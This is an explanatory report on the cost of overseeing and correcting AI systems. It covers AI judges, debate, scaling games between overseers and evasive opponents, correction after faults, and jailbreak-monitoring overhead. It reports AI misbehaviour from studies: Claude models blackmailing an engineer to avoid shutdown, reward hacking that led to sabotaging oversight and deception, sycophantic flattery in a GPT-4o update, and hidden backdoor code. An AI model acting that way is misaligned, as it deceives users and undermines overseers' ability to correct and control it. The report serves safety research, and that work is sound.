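Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work partly by doing simpler versions of it, and companies are automating those first. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If the decline continues, the supply of experts could shrink as demand for their judgment grows, though practice in realistic simulations might replace some of the lost training.

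In an extension of the model, AI systems can do the checking, so more computing also lowers the cost of verification. Catalini and colleagues warn that this saving could be misleading if the checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks.

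## Whether AI can take over the judging

If expert judgments are expensive, one way to spend less is to have AI systems do part of the judging. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they often describe it as supervising systems whose work no person could understand. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the amount of human time required is the more central problem. He argues that people could judge almost any single action if they spent long enough on it, but an AI system takes too many actions for that. The aim is then to get better oversight from each hour of human time.

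Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 changes to a company's software every day, and the company can pay for 100 hours of review. That leaves 36 seconds per change. A reviewer who might find a well-hidden security flaw in a whole day will almost certainly miss it in 36 seconds. A tool that let people find in 36 seconds what used to take ten minutes would be worth as much as 17 times as many reviewers.

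Shlegeris points out that labels can be too slow to arrive as well as too few. Agents may sit idle while waiting for a review, and training works less well when feedback is slow. He adds that if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

### Labels from written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the people who compare answers. Anthropic described an early version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles in ordinary language, such as that an answer shouldn't help anyone commit a crime. A model uses these principles to criticise and rewrite its own draft answers, and developers train it on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Developers use those choices to train a reward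 model, as they would use human labels.

AI labels cost much less than human ones. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4, or 4 cents each. A 52-cent human comparison costs 13 times as much, and a $156 expert review costs 3,900 times as much, though GPT-4's verdicts were a poor substitute for that kind of review. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use AI verdicts to compare models, provide rewards in training and filter AI-written training data.

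People still have to write the principles and check the judge against their own verdicts, because its mistakes distort the scores it gives. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relationship:

**measured score = true score × share of right answers accepted + (1 − true score) × share of wrong answers accepted**

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 83%, and one that is right half the time scores 55%. The measured gap between the two systems is 28 points instead of the true 40.

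A judge can also become less reliable during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The model began slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. Its accuracy on new problems then peaked at 72.6% and fell while its rewards kept rising. This overoptimization also occurs with reward models.

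### Critiques for a human judge

A model can also list possible faults in a piece of work and leave the decision to a person. The person checks whether each fault is real, which saves time if that is quicker than searching the whole work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes invented problems, which people had to spend time dismissing. One of the studies found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise.

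AAAI, a large AI conference, recently tried AI-written reviews of submitted papers. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organisers preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including some about technical accuracy, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The survey recorded opinions, so it can't establish that the reviews caught more errors or saved anyone time.

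There is some reason to doubt that AI judges are accurate. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave models pairs of machine-learning research designs that differed by a single planted flaw. Leading models failed to pick the sound design in many pairs, and their choices depended partly on which design came first. They favoured specific detail and conventional practice even when the flaw was in those features. Real proposals are harder to judge because they may have several weaknesses and come with no sound version for comparison.

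Elasky and colleagues measured how critiques affect judging, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In some runs, a critic based on the same model also said whether it agreed with the solution. The researchers scored the judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions.

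Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In training, accepting a wrong solution is more harmful than rejecting a correct one because it rewards bad work. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument used more computing but changed few verdicts.

The other two pairings showed no significant gain. In both, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined in one of these pairings, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

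### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. The human judge still decides, but only has to weigh the arguments instead of working out the answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Each debate concerned two statements about a little-known area of science or technology, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate takes about three minutes to read.

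Before the debate, 41.3% of people chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, whether true or false.

Sixteen points is a good gain for three minutes of reading. But 57.6% accuracy is only 7.6 points better than a coin toss, so an overseer at that level would still miss many errors. Weighted voting by a group of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but using a group multiplies the human time spent on each verdict.

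Replacing the human judge with an AI model gave mixed results. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as judge, debate raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. A more cooperative format may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

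Debate also made the AI judge harder to exploit in training. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap without using those answers.

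This took more computing, since training was slower and half of it went to the critic. It also required a word limit. The judge favoured longer arguments, so without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

### How little a judge might have to read

In theory, debate could let a judge review a large piece of work with almost no more effort than a small one. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits, or single yes-or-no facts, a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a long computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to a step he says is wrong. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so the judge can settle the debate by checking the step Bob chose.

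**bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3**

For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose and three more for that step's two inputs and its result, or 23 bits in total. For a billion steps, the total is 33 bits, because doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge can check any single step without error. A judge can come close to this when checking a computer program, but a business strategy doesn't divide into steps that are plainly right or wrong. A real debater may also suspect that a long argument is false without being able to find the faulty step.

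### Why an AI judge saves at most half the labels

People also have to measure how well a system performs, and an AI judge may save less work there than its low price suggests. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a developer who wants to know how often a new model is right. People mark a random sample of the model's answers as right or wrong. An AI judge marks the same sample and as many other answers as the developer likes. The developer uses the sample to estimate the judge's bias, then subtracts it from the overall score the judge gives the model.

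Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is right no more often than the model, this can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. Extra verdicts from the judge can't get around the limit. The best possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones:

**share of human labels still needed = 1 − ρ²**

When the judge is right at least half the time but no more accurate than the model, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, and its mistakes obscure the model's.

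Suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and a judge flags all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones. The judge is then also right 90 times in 100. All 80 answers it passes are correct, so the developer can rely on them. Only half of the 20 it flags are wrong, so the developer can't tell from a flag alone whether an answer is wrong.

Statisticians measure this uncertainty as variance. Without the judge, the variance per answer is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With the judge, only the flagged fifth of the answers contribute, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which averages 0.05 over all the answers. The developer therefore still needs 56% as many labels (0.05 ÷ 0.09). Measuring the model's accuracy to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 864 human labels without the judge and 480 with it.

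Other judges with the same accuracy would save fewer labels. If the judge missed five of the wrong answers and flagged five right ones, the developer would need about 693 labels. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90 times in 100 but would save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two standard benchmarks. With simple right-or-wrong verdicts, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They also showed that if a developer skips the human labels, the best model can get the lowest score. This happens on yes-or-no questions when several new models get everything right that the judge does, plus some questions that the judge gets wrong, because the judge counts each of those extra correct answers as an error.

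The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the possible saving rises to a factor of 20. The judge can be more accurate when checking is much easier than doing the task, or when the developer has plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample. In the example, a developer who knew that the judge never missed a wrong answer could have people label only the flagged answers, and would need about 96 labels. But to learn this, the developer would need labels for answers the judge had passed. When Dorner and colleagues sampled separately from different groups of answers, AI verdicts still rarely cut the number of labels needed for leading models by more than half.

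The result is about a model's average performance. It doesn't limit how much an AI judge can help with other work, such as finding a particular mistake or choosing training examples.

### What happens when the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent that tries to get past it. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

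**chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))**

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The table shows the estimated chance of success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

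| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the secret killer among them | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots harmful code hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Overseer |

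Success in Debate looks much higher than in the other games, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

These estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate ability. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next, and so on up to the strongest. Each check is easier when the gap in ability is smaller, but every check has to succeed. If four independent checks each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 66%.

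The exact percentages are a poor guide to real systems because the researchers instructed the models to act as opponents, and a person could often have spotted the hidden code easily. The differences between the games are more informative, because they suggest that the effect of a gap depends heavily on the task.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found evidence of the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warn about. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

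Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with even more overlap between models from the same developer. If the trend continues, switching to a more accurate judge may help a developer less than the gain in accuracy suggests.

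Using several judges only partly solves the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

**equivalent independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)**

In one test, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, picked the better of two answers about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The panel was therefore worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges, so a developer who pays for three verdicts gets less than half the evidence that three independent judges would provide.

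Adding weaker models to a panel of AI judges increases variety but also brings in more mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes the judges share.

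Shared mistakes also limit the saving from using a cheap judge first and passing doubtful cases to a more expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the two kinds of judge tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases on helped little.

### Can overseers keep up?

Overseers may improve along with the models they oversee, since a developer can use each new model to judge the next. Whether this keeps the cost of oversight level depends on how much the same improvement in general ability helps the overseer compared with the model being overseen.

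Suppose an overseer and its opponent start with equal ratings, and both then improve by 400 points in general ability. If that adds 400 points to the opponent's rating in the game but only 200 to the overseer's, the overseer's chance of success falls from 50% to 24%. If the overseer gains 400 and the opponent 200, it rises to 76%. If both gain the same amount, the developer doesn't have to spend more on checks to keep it at 50%.

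In the experiments by Engels and colleagues, overseers gained more than opponents in three of the four games. The exception, Backdoor Code, resembles work that AI agents already do. But the stronger models won more often in that game because more of their code worked, not because they hid the harmful code better.

More computing can sometimes make up for a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated. The extra round raises computing costs but doesn't add human reviews.

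Human labels are still needed even if judges improve at the same rate as models. If each new judge is only as accurate as the model it judges, the limit found by Dorner and colleagues applies every time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within two points would always take at least 432 human labels, half of the original 864. Those labels would cost about $225 at 52 cents for a one-minute comparison, or about $67,000 if the work became so difficult that each label took a $156 expert review.

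That bill falls substantially if the judge is much more accurate than the model. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the minimum drops to about 43 expert labels, or $6,700. A developer is most likely to get such a judge where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

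## What it costs to correct a system once a fault is found

If a person or an AI judge finds a fault that affects only one piece of work, correcting it may just mean redoing that work. If the system has already acted, or is likely to repeat the mistake, there are four main kinds of correction.

| Kind of correction | What people have to find | What they change | What they test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
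| Undoing an action | Everything the action affected | The affected records, files or payments | Whether everything is back as it should be |
| Adding a rule or filter | A description of the fault that also covers new cases | The system's instructions, or the software around it | Whether the rule stops the fault without blocking good work |
| Further training | Examples of the right behaviour and, ideally, the cause of the fault | The model itself | The fault, and everything else the model does |
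| Withdrawing a version | An earlier version without the fault | The version that people use | Whether the old version still works with everything around it |

The cost of undoing an action depends heavily on how soon someone notices it. Suppose an agent enters a hundred wrong prices into a shop's database on Monday morning. That afternoon, the staff can restore the previous night's backup and lose very little. By Friday, restoring that backup would erase the week's orders, so they would have to correct each price and refund customers who overpaid. Neither repair changes the agent, so it could make the same mistake again.

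A rule can prevent a fault quickly, but only in the cases it describes. Further training can reach cases that nobody described, but it can also spoil behaviour that was fine before, so the developer has to test much more than the original fault. Withdrawing a version doesn't require anyone to understand the cause, but users lose whatever that version did better, and it works only if the developer controls the copies that people use.

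### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to use several of these corrections in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

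OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days, and restoring the old one couldn't undo anything they had done on the faulty one's advice.

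The update's automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The cause was also hard to spot in advance. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time can miss a problem like this, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

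OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception even when user tests look good, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give early feedback. These checks add to the cost of every release, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. One fault can therefore raise the cost of testing long after the company fixes it.

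### How much computing alignment training takes

For several years, training a model to behave well took very little computing compared with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day). Training the largest InstructGPT model on written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Together, these two steps used less than 2% as much computing as pre-training, but they made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

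The share was even smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training (all the training after pre-training) took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. At the report's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $10,000. The figure probably leaves out the cost of DeepSeek's R1 models, whose reasoning V3 was trained to copy.

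Post-training has since come to use much more computing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to use about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training in most language models. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to improve models' reasoning with far more post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training computing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training computing to the same amount in eight months, so Epoch AI did not expect this growth to continue much beyond a year.

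Post-training now takes up most of the computing for some models. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the computing for Cursor's Composer 2.5, a coding model released in May 2026, went into Cursor's post-training. The company had started from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

It's unclear how far reinforcement learning's share of training compute will grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that the share should increase as the total compute budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which studies a simplified mathematical model of training, finds that the best share rises at first and then falls.

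Much of the extra computing goes toward skills such as coding rather than correction, but it makes repeating a stage of training more expensive. If post-training accounts for 1% of the total computing, a developer who discovers a faulty reward can rerun the whole stage for very little. If it accounts for 85%, rerunning the stage costs nearly as much as the original model did, so the developer has a strong reason to repair the finished model with a small amount of further training, if that works.

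### Reversing emergent misalignment

A small repair can work surprisingly well against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. Training on bad advice in other subjects had the same effect. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

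The researchers then trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, and that 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned. The repair took one-fiftieth as many examples as the bad training, and it needed almost no human labels because GPT-4o had written the examples.

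The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from a different field mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading but don't fully reverse what the model first learned.

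Surface features of the examples may also make a repair look faster than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and further training on risky examples no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. The study used a different model and different data from OpenAI's, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but a developer would need to rule out surface features as the explanation for a quick repair before relying on it.

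### What ordinary safety training leaves behind

Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found a fault that was harder to correct. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) gives the study's main result, that reward hacking in Anthropic's real training environments led to misalignment in safety tests and in realistic agent tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still misbehaved in some contexts after Anthropic applied RLHF. More varied safety training worked better, as did inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate hacking with bad behaviour in general.

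Dubiński and colleagues showed how a repair can hide a fault. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then repaired it by training it on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, misaligned answers were ten times as common, at 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

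Mixing good and bad examples in the same training hid much more misalignment. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 25% when the coding prompt was used.

The OpenAI and Anthropic results therefore differ partly because the researchers tested different kinds of prompts. A repair can remove misalignment from a model's answers to everyday questions but leave it in answers to prompts that resemble the bad training. The results of testing also depend on the type of fault. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, so anyone relying on that test alone would have seen no need for a repair.

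The repairs also differed in how closely they matched the fault. OpenAI's most successful repair used secure code to correct a fault that came from insecure code. Ordinary RLHF uses mostly conversations, which probably have little to do with the coding tasks where reward hacking begins.

### Searching for a repair that works

Anthropic found a similar mismatch in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of a model using tools as an agent. They tried several sets of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took a harmful action in three kinds of scenario. They give the size of each set in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

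| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason more about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

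The best set was the smallest, so the final repair needed little computing. But the researchers had to discover which data worked, and small differences in the data had large effects. When they left out one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the advice data reduced harmful actions only to 19%. They describe trying many versions of the data as one of the most important parts of the work. Each version needs its own training run and tests.

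The same is true of AI development more widely. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training the open model took about nine days, with each stage run several times using different settings. Repeatedly testing the intermediate versions also took a significant share of the computing.

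Confirming that a fault is gone can be even harder. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the test score but did not improve the results of a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. Goodhart's law applies here too, so the developer has to keep other tests in reserve or write new ones.

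Even a modest check can involve more data than the repair. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of eight questions, or 800 answers for each combination of model and prompt type. OpenAI's quickest repair used about 120 examples. Rarer faults need larger samples, and a developer who doesn't know which prompts trigger the fault has to try many kinds.

Examining the model's internal activity may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they associate with toxic characters. This pattern became stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while their misalignment test still detected no misalignment. They found the pattern by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so it's less clear how well the method would detect an unfamiliar fault.

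### Why a later model may need the repair again

Further training can undo a repair. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model from OpenAI to follow a written set of rules, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking them. The model learned to break the rules, although some effects of the earlier training survived. Continuing to reward good behaviour at the same time slowed the damage in one experiment but didn't reduce it in another.

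Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that the model's behaviour kept improving. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the improvements. A developer who next trains the model on coding tasks with exploitable rewards can't count on the same outcome.

Blocking the internal patterns behind a fault may not fix it permanently. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that strongly suppressed emergent misalignment during one pass through the bad training data. The misalignment returned with longer training, possibly because other patterns that weren't blocked could also produce it.

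A model built from new pre-training doesn't inherit the repair at all, but the developer can reuse the data and tests. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. The cost of correcting one fault by further training is then roughly:

**total cost = finding the fault and a repair + number of versions × (applying the repair + testing)**

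Suppose a company spends $500,000 to find a fault and a repair that works, then $2,000 to train the repair into each version of the system and $50,000 to test each one. Over ten versions, it spends $1.02 million, of which only $20,000 goes to training the repair. Halving the cost of that training would save $10,000, while halving the cost of testing would save $250,000.

The search has to start again when a new kind of fault appears. In July 2026, a year after the first report on blackmail, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

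## What automated monitoring costs in use

Tests before release cover only the situations the developer thought to test. Once people are using a system, monitors have to catch what the tests missed. A large service handles far too many messages for people to read, so software checks all of them and picks out the few that need a closer look. Developers usually report the overhead of this monitoring, which is the extra computing it needs as a percentage of the computing needed to run the system itself.

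### Classifiers, probes and cascades

A text classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that reads a message and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. Its cost depends on its size and on how much text it processes. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's 2025 paper on such a system, explains how to estimate the overhead using the average number of tokens each classifier would read and write, based on a random sample of 1,000 exchanges from the Claude.ai chatbot. Anthropic's classifiers write at most one token per verdict. A classifier that sets out its reasoning first costs more to run because it has to generate that text too.

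A probe needs much less computation than a separate monitoring model because it reuses work the guarded model has already done. For every token, a language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the computation for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 calculations per token. Reading the same token with a separate model of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion calculations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

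Each probe depends on the activations of a particular model, so a developer who releases a new model generally has to train a new probe. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the activations, so it has to rely on the developer's probes or run its own text classifier.

In a cascade, a cheap check examines everything and escalates suspicious cases to a more expensive one:

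**overhead = cost of the cheap check + share escalated × cost of the costly check**

Suppose the cheap check costs 0.1% as much as serving the system, the costly check costs 40%, and 5% of cases are escalated. The overhead is 0.1% + 5% × 40%, or 2.1%, compared with 40% for running the costly check on everything. If the cheap check escalated 20% of cases, the overhead would be 8.1%. If it escalated 5% but cost 10% as much as serving, the overhead would be 12%, most of it from the cheap check.

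The costly check never runs on a harmful case that the cheap check lets through. Developers therefore set the cheap check to escalate generously. They can do this because a user whose request is escalated still gets an answer unless the costly check also flags it.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, especially those used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the 2025 version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. The version that followed raises computing costs by about 1%.

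Cunningham and colleagues made three changes. They first replaced the separate classifiers for the user's message and the model's answer with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, because some harmful answers look innocent without the question. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. At each stage, paid testers tried to break the system. The table shows how many serious weaknesses they found, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

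| System | Computing (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

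Nearly 90% of the last saving came from cutting the cost of the first check to almost nothing, and the rest came from escalating less traffic. In the third system, the small classifier accounted for 21.4 of the 27.8 points of cost, or about 77%. The other 6.4 points came from sending about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier, which would therefore have cost about 64 points on all traffic. The probe costs almost nothing and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the cascade formula gives 5.5% of 64, or 3.5 points, which matches the table.

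The two headline percentages are harder to compare because they have different baselines. The 23.7% is relative to the cost of running an earlier Claude model, while Anthropic gives the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. A classifier that costs 2 cents per conversation would add 20% to the cost of a 10-cent conversation but only 4% to that of a 50-cent one. Anthropic tested the new system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to use than Opus 4.0, so the percentage there may well have been above 1%. The table avoids this problem by comparing the monitoring systems with each other, and still shows a reduction of more than 96%.

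How much refusals improved also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 classifiers, which raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The two systems without a probe refused even less.

### Google's probes for Gemini

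Google DeepMind has developed similar monitors for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the cascade to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first step that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of candidates. According to *Exstill* (2026), which summarises the results, Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small general-purpose model. The combination is more accurate than Flash alone and costs roughly a fiftieth as much.

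The one-fiftieth figure is a share of what it would cost to run Flash on all traffic, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1% of serving cost. It is also lower than the simple formula predicts, since sending 8% of traffic to Flash should cost at least 8% (about a twelfth) as much as sending all of it. The escalated cases may be shorter than average, or the two figures may come from different settings.

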